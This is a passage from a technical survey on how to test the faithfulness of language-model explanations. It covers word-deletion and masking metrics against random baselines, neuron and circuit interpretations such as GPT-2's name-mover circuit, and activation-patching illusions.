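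Measures based on deletion can also give contradictory results for the same explanation. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) give the example of a small network that classified "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. They ranked four explanations of this classification by sufficiency, and again by the smallest share of words that had to be deleted, most important first, to change it. LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency and first on the other measure. The opposite was true of the explanation that scored each word by deleting it alone.

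To find out which measures deserve more trust, Chan and colleagues paired explanations from standard methods with random scores for the same text. They counted how often each measure rated the real explanation as more faithful, using 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models. The table gives the averages and the number of model runs each measure needs per text.

| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
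|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with the effect of deleting each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

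The last measure did so badly because deleting one word seldom changes the answer, so most pairs are tied. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but about a quarter of the time even these failed to rank the real explanation above random scores.

That quarter is hard to interpret because the study assumes that the real explanation is very likely to be more faithful than the random scores. If the random scores are in fact more faithful in a fifth of the pairs, a measure that identifies the more faithful one 93% of the time would score only 76% here (0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.07 ≈ 0.76). The result could come from poor measures or from poor explanations, and a separate test is needed to tell whether the methods beat random scores.

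### Comparing explanations with random ones

Basu and Chakraborty ran that test on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 500 texts per task, they kept the 20% of words that a method scored highest and removed the rest. They compared the result with 50 random selections of the same number of words. The method's win rate is the share of random selections that preserved less of the model's original prediction than the method's selection did. A method that does no better than chance would average about 50%. They call a method faithful if its average is above 60%, and treat an average of 55% or less as no evidence of faithfulness.

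The researchers removed words in two ways. They either deleted each unwanted word or replaced it with one drawn from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away the label. In their example, keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" leaves "gorgeous seductive" after deletion and "gorgeous a seductive an" after replacement. Replacement keeps the text at its original length and makes its vocabulary more normal, but the result is hardly natural English, so the comparison is between two kinds of unnatural text.

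The table gives the win rates for attention weights, with deletion first and replacement second.

| Model | Review sentences | Whole film reviews | Relation between two sentences | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
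| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

In 5 of the 28 cases, changing how words were removed moved the result across the 55% threshold. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, where attention had one of the best results with deletion but did worse than random with replacement. Gradient scores for the same model and task were between 83% and 84% with both, so switching from deletion to replacement also reverses which method looks better.

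Basu and Chakraborty suggest that the direction of the gap depends on the length of the text. Deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of the 21 cases with short texts, while replacement did so for four of the seven models on whole reviews. Two of those four gaps exceed 20 points, so they probably reflect a real effect, perhaps because deleting most of a long review damages it more than replacing the words does. But four models out of seven is weak support for a general rule.

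### Worse than random

Win rates were below 50% in 18 of the 56 English settings with deletion, 14 for gradients and 4 for attention. On review sentences, gradients fell below 50% for five of the seven models. Gradients often gave the highest score to an unimportant word near the start of the sentence. For Llama 3.1, the top-scoring word in a phrase containing "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive" was "a", which preserved less of the prediction than any random selection did.

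Half of these 18 explanations may be no worse than random. They score within five points of 50%, and the 95% intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other settings extend up to 5.5 points either side. The other nine include GPT-2's gradients on sentence pairs, which score 29.5%, too low to be explained by chance.

Many of these failures would have gone unnoticed without the random selections. Basu and Chakraborty tested 120 further settings, deleting sentences from models' written reasoning instead of words from the input. They compared raw comprehensiveness, counting 0.5 or more as good, with the win rate. The two measures led to different conclusions in 53 settings, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. For one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, deleting almost anything had a large effect on common-sense questions, so the raw score was 0.95 even though the chosen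 sentences beat only 19% of random selections.

Readers also cannot identify the bad explanations by looking at them, because win rates on sentence pairs were almost unrelated to human annotations (see the first section).

### Can a claim be limited to a task?

The strongest evidence for a claim about attention on a single task comes from relating two sentences. Attention's win rate on this task exceeded 60% for all seven models under deletion, and for all except Llama 3.2 under replacement. For Llama 3.2, replacement therefore contradicts a claim based on deletion alone. The task does not predict how well gradients perform, since their win rates under deletion ranged from 29.5% for GPT-2 to 97.2% for Llama 3.1.

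A claim about attention in Qwen 2.5 would be at least as well supported, since its win rate was above 59% on all four tasks with both removal methods. Of the 28 combinations of model and task, 15 had win rates above 55% with both methods. Agreement between the two tests is stronger evidence than either result alone, but both tests keep only a fifth of the words, so they may share a flaw.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. With five prompts for the same review sentences, GPT-2's win rate for attention ranged from 43% to 73%. On sentence pairs, its win rate for gradients was 15% with one prompt and 69% with another. The sentence-pair result is an extreme case, because GPT-2 chose the right relation only 31% to 34% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing among three answers. Still, a claim about "sentiment in GPT-2" is too broad if the next user will phrase the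 request differently.

The source of the texts can matter as much as the task. On German sentiment, GPT-2's win rate for attention was 52.4% for texts originally written in German, but 34.1% for review sentences machine-translated from English. A claim such as "faithful for sentiment" is therefore too broad unless it specifies the model, the prompt and the source of the texts.

### Checking a single explanation

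The comparison with random selections also works on a single text, but the 60% threshold is too lenient there, because a random selection would beat more than 60% of other random selections about 40% of the time. The example with "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 46 of 50 random selections with deletion, which gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/51, or about 0.10. With replacement it beat 34, for a p-value of 0.33. Basu and Chakraborty label these results "faithful" and "weakly faithful", but neither is significant at the conventional 5% level.

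Testing many texts individually requires even more random selections. In a separate experiment with BERT on 500 review sentences, 11.4% of LIME's explanations were significantly better than random, but none of those from Integrated Gradients, attention or plain gradients were. However, Basu and Chakraborty used 100 random selections per text, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/101. After their correction for running 500 tests at once, no text could pass unless at least 50 did, so the zeros may mean only that the test was too coarse to detect a smaller number. Someone who needs to check the explanation of one applicant's refusal could avoid this problem by testing it alone against several thousand random selections.

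### Training a model for the test

If damaged text causes problems because the model has never seen any, developers can include some in training. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random, with the original label. This made the models much more robust to missing words but lowered their accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets.

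On models trained this way, they compared LIME, Integrated Gradients and other methods with a random search, which tries random highlights and keeps the one with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Only their own, more systematic search consistently beat random search. Random search is a stronger baseline than a single random highlight, because it uses the measure to choose among many. Even so, a user who cares about one of these measures may do better to search directly for a good highlight than to use a well-known explanation method.

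Madsen and colleagues developed a version that covers any amount of masking. Half the texts in each training batch stay intact, and each of the others has a random share of its words masked, from none to all. On 16 datasets this did not reduce RoBERTa's accuracy on intact text, although training took about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed on two artificial tasks. With every word masked, the models now did at least as well as always giving the most common answer.

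Random masks may differ from masks on the most important words, so Madsen and colleagues also checked the masked texts that each explanation method produced. They tested whether the model's internal activations on these texts were unusual compared with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently, and ordinary models often failed. Passing can't prove that the masked texts are familiar to the model.

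The researchers masked the top-scoring words a few at a time, recalculating the scores after each step. They then compared the fall in performance with the fall from random masking. The table shows the area between the two performance curves in percentage points. Higher is better, and zero means the scores did no better than random. Signed scores distinguish words that support the answer from words that count against it, while unsigned scores give only the size of the effect.

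| Word scores | Review sentences | Questions about short artificial stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, unsigned | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, unsigned | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Masking one word at a time, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one word at a time, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
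| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Most methods beat random masking, which is better than one might expect from ordinary models. But signed gradient × input did worse than random masking on review sentences, even though the model had trained on masked text. Unfamiliar text therefore can't be the whole reason gradient-based explanations fail.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are the most faithful. These methods also most resemble the test, because masking one word at a time directly measures what the test measures, and the search optimises the test's own result. Their high scores show that they predict the effects of masking, but not that they identify the model's reasons in every sense. On the story questions, signed Integrated Gradients did as well as masking one word at a time.

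It is unclear whether masked training made the explanations more faithful. The obvious comparison would be to run the same test on an ordinary model, but Madsen and colleagues consider the test invalid for such models. They instead compare their results with those of an older procedure that retrains the model after each round of masking. Their results are better (40.4% of the theoretical maximum against 26.1%, for plain gradients on review sentences), but the older procedure scores different models and leaks information about the correct labels.

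Basu and Chakraborty object to a similar proposal. They argue that adapting a model to damaged text changes the model being tested, while an auditor needs to know about the model in use. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the adapted model into use. A lender that trains its own classifier could do the same with little extra work, but someone who sends requests to another company's language model could not. Findings about an adapted copy would not automatically apply to the original.

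Their method also relies on a type of model that already learns to fill in masks, whereas most chatbots learn to predict the next word. For next-word models, masks can do more harm than deletion. Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on 100 review sentences and found that the win rate for attention fell from 59.8% with deletion to about 13% with masks. However, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, by Madsen and colleagues, cites work that extended the training approach to GPT-2.

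### Agreement and validity in a larger model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* turns this approach into a definition of faithfulness, based on the conditions of agreement and validity from the first section. Agreement requires that, for every intervention in the stated set,

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the measured change in the model's output score, Δ̂ is the change predicted from the explanation alone and ξ is the tolerance. However well the scores predict the result, deleting words from an ordinary classifier's input violates validity, because the model never trained on such text.

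This limits the test to inputs like those the model was trained on, rather than to natural inputs. A review with half its words masked is not natural, but it is a valid input for a model trained on millions like it.

Guide Labs, the company behind the definition, built an 8-billion-parameter language model to satisfy it. Steerling-8B learns to write by restoring masked words, so masks are familiar to it from the start of training. Before each output, the model also expresses its internal state as a sum of about 33,000 named concepts, a larger number of unnamed ones and a remainder. The output score for any word is then exactly

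score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Agreement is perfect at this final step because the contributions add up by construction. The two kinds of concept together accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions on average, leaving 12.4% unexplained. The share explained in human terms is smaller than 87.6%, because the unnamed concepts have no description that a person could read. The sum also does not explain how the earlier layers produced the concepts.

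There is less evidence for word scores. Guide Labs calculates them with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The path from the mask to the real word passes through blends of the two, and the model trained on masks and real words but not on blends. If all the words move along their paths together, as they usually do in this method, the scores add up to the effect of masking everything, but a word's score may not match the effect of masking that word alone. The four measures of interpretability that Guide Labs tracked all concern concepts, so none tests whether the word scores meet the agreement condition.

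Results from the model itself illustrate why validity matters. After the main phase of training, Guide Labs tried to steer the output towards a topic by adding that concept's direction to the activations. The topic appeared, but the text was much less fluent than when a prompt requested the topic, and about a third of concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributed both problems to the lack of such additions in training. In a controlled comparison, four short phases of training with them modestly raised the quality of steered text, from 0.99 to 1.14 on a scale of 0 to 2, and the presence of the topic, from 1.21 to 1.24.

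The loss in ability appears tolerable. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. In smaller models, all four measures of interpretability improved as computing power increased. But Steerling-8B's developers designed it from scratch to be explained, so it offers little help in explaining existing models.

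### Words that occur together

A more basic objection applies to any test that stays close to natural text. Words in such text are correlated, and when two of them carry the same evidence, it may be impossible to tell from the text which one the model uses. Suppose "superb" and "masterpiece" always appear together in a collection of reviews. A model that relies only on "superb" and another that relies only on "masterpiece" would agree on every review. Telling them apart requires a text with only one of the words, which the collection doesn't contain.

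Masking can create that text, but a model may also use each word as a backup for the other. In a hypothetical case, the probability of a positive answer is 0.95 with both words, 0.94 with either one masked and 0.50 with both masked. Masking one word at a time gives each a score of 0.01, which suggests that neither matters much. Those scores satisfy the agreement condition for single masks but not for the pair, where they predict a fall of 0.02 and the actual fall is 0.45.

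Madsen and colleagues recalculate the scores after each round of masking for this reason. Once "superb" is masked, "masterpiece" scores 0.44 and is masked next. Recalculating makes the test fairer to the method but also changes what is being tested. A user normally sees one list of scores for the intact text, and in this example that list would be misleading even if the method passed the test.

Retraining makes the problem worse, because a new model trained with "superb" masked throughout the data can learn to use "masterpiece" instead and lose no accuracy. A correct explanation of the original model then looks wrong. Training with random masks may have a similar but milder effect, since the model often has to answer with "superb" hidden and so may learn to use "masterpiece" as well. Madsen and colleagues found that accuracy on intact text stayed the same, but two models can be equally accurate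 and rely on different words. The model that is easiest to test may therefore rely on somewhat different words from the one its developers would otherwise have used.

How much this matters depends on the question. If an applicant's income and postcode always go together in a lender's records, predictions for similar applicants will be right whichever one the model uses. But an applicant who was refused wants to know which one it used, and so does a regulator if postcode stands in for race. To find out, we need inputs in which the two don't go together. Real records can supply these if the correlation is imperfect, as in later tests on medical and other data. Otherwise someone has to construct them, and the reliability of the answer depends on how well the model has been prepared for such inputs.

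## Studies of internal mechanisms across datasets and tasks

Accounts of a network's internals also depend on which inputs researchers choose. To find out what a neuron responds to, or which attention heads carry out a task, they run the model on a collection of text and record its activations. An account that is right for that collection may be wrong for another, or for part of the same collection.

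### One neuron, several apparent meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to find the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT's final layer, where 768 neurons represent each sentence. Within the same model, the top sentences for neuron 221 shared a different pattern in each dataset. In questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they were about people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase.

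To see how common this is, the researchers used four datasets with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was a random sample or the top sentences for a direction in the network, which could be a single neuron or a random combination of all 768. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, 27 of the 33 sets from random directions and 4 of the 29 random samples. But the patterns often changed with the dataset, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

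Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be close together and share a topic, whether or not the neuron encodes that topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the activation space, so each has its own group of extreme sentences. Some annotators found patterns much more often than others, with one finding 23 patterns in 40 sets and another finding 40 patterns in 25 sets.

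The paper distinguishes global concepts, which become steadily more common along a direction in any text, from dataset-level concepts, which do so only within one dataset. To look for both, the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs rose in all four datasets or fell in all four. That figure would be about 0.06% if the trends in different datasets were unrelated, so BERT does have some global directions. But about 95% of the steady trends in the general Wikipedia sample did not hold in all three of the other datasets.

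These results don't refute the claim that, among Quora questions, those about songs activate neuron 221 most strongly, since that claim is limited to one dataset. But it covers less than it may seem to, because ten sentences out of 164,246 are little evidence of how the neuron behaves on the rest.

### Simplified models on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To decide which bracket to close, the second attention layer compares a "query" vector at the current position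 with a "key" vector at each earlier position. The researchers reduced these vectors to a few directions and left the rest of the network unchanged.

With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfectly accurate but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the original. Another simplification, which put all the attention on the highest-scoring position, matched the original on new arrangements. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, the original was about 75% accurate and this second version did slightly better, so studying it alone would have led someone to overestimate the original.

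The directions with the most variation seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These may be enough for familiar strings, but new strings require finer distinctions that account for little of the variation. Friedman and colleagues think choosing the directions from a wider range of inputs would close some of the gaps, though it could still miss features the network represents only weakly.

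The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models that predict the next character of Java functions. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference. The gap was largest on predictions that required a precise lookup. Simplifying one head lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

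Most of these simplifications could be called faithful if the claim were limited to familiar inputs. But people often interpret a model to predict what it will do in new situations, and agreement on familiar inputs turned out to be weak evidence that a simplification would match the model there.

### A circuit for naming the recipient

One of the most studied circuits in a language model is for the naming task that Sutter and colleagues used, such as continuing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Linguists call Mary the indirect object. Kevin Wang and four co-authors published the circuit in 2023 after studying GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, use a version with 26 heads, which work roughly as follows:

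- Early heads detect that one of the names has appeared twice.
- "S-inhibition" heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name (S stands for subject).
- "Name mover" heads attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

The circuit also contains backup name movers, which take over if someone ablates the main ones, and negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

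To score a circuit, researchers leave its heads running and overwrite the outputs of all the others. Under mean ablation, they replace each output with its average over similar prompts, in this case prompts with three different names, so that no name repeats. Under resample ablation, they use the output from a single such prompt. They then measure the margin, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. With m for the average margin over many prompts, the usual measure of a circuit's faithfulness is

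F = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m_empty is the average margin with nothing left running except what the test always keeps. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same average margin as the full model. The 26-head circuit scores 0.956 under mean ablation.

An average can hide prompts on which the model and the circuit disagree. Suppose a model has a margin of 3 on 99 prompts and −1 on one prompt, where it gives the wrong name. Its average margin is 2.96. A circuit with the same margins on the first 99 prompts and a margin of 1 on the last averages 2.98. If m_empty is 0, F = 1.007, which looks almost perfect even though the circuit gives the right name on the only prompt the model gets wrong.

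### The model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly and those it gets wrong. The model gave the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. They tested the manual circuit and circuits from three automated methods, which all select connections so that the circuit's output stays close to the full model's. ACDC, for example, tests connections one at a time and drops those whose removal barely changes the output. The table gives the share of the model's answers that each circuit reproduced.

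| Circuit | Correct answers, mean ablation | Errors, mean ablation | Correct answers, resample ablation | Errors, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (26 heads) | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

A program that always gave the correct name would reproduce all of GPT-2's correct answers and none of its errors. Under mean ablation, all four circuits agree with that program more often than with GPT-2. There are only two names to choose from, so choosing at random would reproduce half of the errors.

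Because GPT-2 makes so few errors on this task, the manual circuit agrees with it on nearly 99% of prompts. A claim that the circuit is faithful would therefore pass most checks on randomly chosen prompts. A sample of 300 would contain only two or three of GPT-2's errors on average, and about 7% of such samples would contain none. But a developer probably most wants to explain these errors, and the circuit gives the right answer on most of them, so it cannot show why GPT-2 got those prompts wrong.

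The rarity of errors in the examples used to select a circuit is at most part of the reason the methods miss them. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's selection, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They also studied Gemma-2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions. It got 38% of the examples used for selection wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced only 54.4% of its wrong choices, compared with 80.3% of its correct ones.

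The model may also have favoured its wrong answers only narrowly, so that a small disturbance can reverse them. To check this, the researchers paired each error with a correct answer that the model had favoured by a similar margin. On the naming task, the gap hardly changed for the manual circuit, which reproduced 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. In some other settings, narrow margins explained the whole gap. On science questions, one circuit for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the paired ones, compared with 54.9% of errors.

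In a task about completing the documentation of Python functions, the EAP-IG circuit for a small transformer reproduced errors about as often as correct answers under mean ablation (69.4% and 65.6%). The size of the gap between these two rates can mislead, however. For the manual circuit on the same task, switching from mean to resample ablation narrowed the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because the share of correct answers it reproduced fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

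Zhang and colleagues then looked for parts missing from the manual naming circuit. They selected 63 of 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one kind of position in the prompt. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit therefore reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced only 20%.

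The researchers also traced how the missing heads cause some of the errors. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 predicts "Courtney". The added heads send information about the object (the bone) to the S-inhibition heads, which then cause the name movers to copy the wrong name. When the researchers replaced that information with the equivalent for "snack", the circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the published circuit contains the heads that produce the wrong name, but lacks some of the heads that influence them.

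The larger circuit still misses a quarter of the errors and has more than three times as many parts. On another 5,200 prompts, its agreement on correct answers was 0.85 points below the original's, more than the half-point drop the researchers had set as their limit. For a user trying to explain one wrong answer, the best evidence is still a check that the circuit gives that same wrong answer, which takes only one extra run.

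### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may reproduce all of a network's answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that gave the right output every time. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps such as AND and OR, or 45,543 in total.

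A neuron can have several interpretations, depending on which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If anything above 0.5 counts as 1, the neuron computes OR, but if only values above 1.5 count, it computes AND. Both describe its activations accurately, and an interpretation of the later layers can build on either, provided it uses the same cutoff.

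Méloux and colleagues also took the reverse approach, starting from two algorithms for the task and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's variables. They tested the matches with interchange interventions, the swaps used to test causal abstraction. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because it left the network less spare capacity.

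Many of these explanations can be true together if people claim only that a circuit is *sufficient*, as in the toy network, where either node A or node B was enough to produce the output. The explanations conflict when someone presents one of them as *the* mechanism. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the smallest circuit doesn't resolve this conflict, since it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation because it has one more node. They consider it reasonable not to require a unique explanation if the purpose is to predict or control the network.

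Their networks had only two inputs, so the tests imposed few constraints. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), looks for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task they used, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the correct continuation was the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three samples for each of these five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

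The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, circuits from two samples of the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, and circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. The gap between the two figures is small but statistically reliable, and a researcher who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words.

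Further tests suggest that it does not. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that ACDC had selected for only one band and added them to the connections common to all five conditions. Depending on the model, this raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the band itself. A core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

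Méloux and colleagues had asked whether non-uniqueness would disappear in larger models, and these results indicate that it persists. The results are also reassuring, because the different circuits seem to be samples of one mechanism. A claim about the core of connections that keeps reappearing has much better support than the fragile claim that one exact list of connections copies the word.

The choice of words still matters when a researcher has only one circuit. In the largest model, circuits found on the two more frequent bands reached 71.7% accuracy on the less frequent words, while circuits found on the less frequent words reached 92.1% on the more frequent ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for less frequent words being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. If so, the mechanism may be the same, but a circuit found on common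 words only partly explains how the model copies rarer ones. Because the transfer tests measured accuracy and the larger models got at least 92.9% of prompts right, the tests are weak evidence on whether the shared core would reproduce the models' errors.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly the test isolates the circuit. Many studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component, including connections that the method excluded. In the copying task, this looser test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

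### Patching in a pathway the model does not use

Activation patching overwrites part of a network with its value from another input. A model given "The Colosseum is in" would normally continue with "Rome". If it says "Paris" after a researcher copies in one component's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in", that component probably matters for recalling locations. Researchers also patch along a single direction within a component. With h and h′ for the activations on the two inputs and v for a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

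h_patched = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a direction in a model's activations can change the output as intended even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. The paper's toy network copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

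Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from an input of 5, so h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third unit alone, gives

(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2)(1, 1, 0)/√2 = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 again. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to switch on the second unit. No input to this network could produce the activation (3, 2, 1). As with deleted words, the test puts the model in a state that it never meets in normal use.

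Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 small on the naming task. They searched for directions that encode which of the two names came first, by optimising directly for the effect of the patch. One search was in layer 8's MLP, a block that processes each position separately and isn't part of the published circuit. Another was in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. To test each direction, they removed the part that cannot affect the output and patched along what was left. The first column of figures in the table gives the average fall in the model's margin for the correct name. A fall of more than 100% means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

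| Patch | Fall in margin | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, and most of that effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same change. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching can find faithful directions, but that a successful patch isn't enough evidence by itself.

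In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the search method, object to the word "illusion". They argue that the test would also reject a faithful direction. In the toy network, the third unit is the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8.

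This calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes the test after all. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this network can affect the output and both remainders point along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the faithful one. The toy network is therefore too simple for the test to distinguish the two directions. In GPT-2's MLP layer, up to 768 of the 3,072 dimensions can affect the output, so two remainders can point in different directions, and the results in the table do differ.

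Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They would treat a direction that switches 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, because they got around 85% on a similar measure in their own study of another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the margin because several components often share a signal, and three components that each moved the margin by half would together reliably change the answer. On either view, the MLP direction is a poor explanation of how GPT-2 chooses a name.

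The remaining disagreement is about what a patch should establish. Wu and colleagues regard these effects as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should find. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once each side states its aim. A direction that changes the answer is useful for controlling the model even if the model does not normally use it, but a pathway that exists only during the patch does not explain why the model gave its usual answer.

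### Dividing the inputs between explanations

If an explanation of a network passes 70% of its tests, it may be right for most inputs or misleading about all of them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) address this ambiguity by assigning different explanations to different inputs and leaving some inputs unexplained.

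Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. At a given layer, the network might have added X and Y but not yet Z, or Y and Z but not yet X. To test the first account, a researcher runs the network on 4 + 2 + 8 and replaces its supposed value for X + Y with the one from 3 + 9 + 7. If the account is right, that value changes from 6 to 12 and the answer changes from 14 to 20. In the early layers, the network still held the three numbers separately, and by the last layer it had added them all. In between, each partial-sum account predicted the answer correctly for only some of the swaps.

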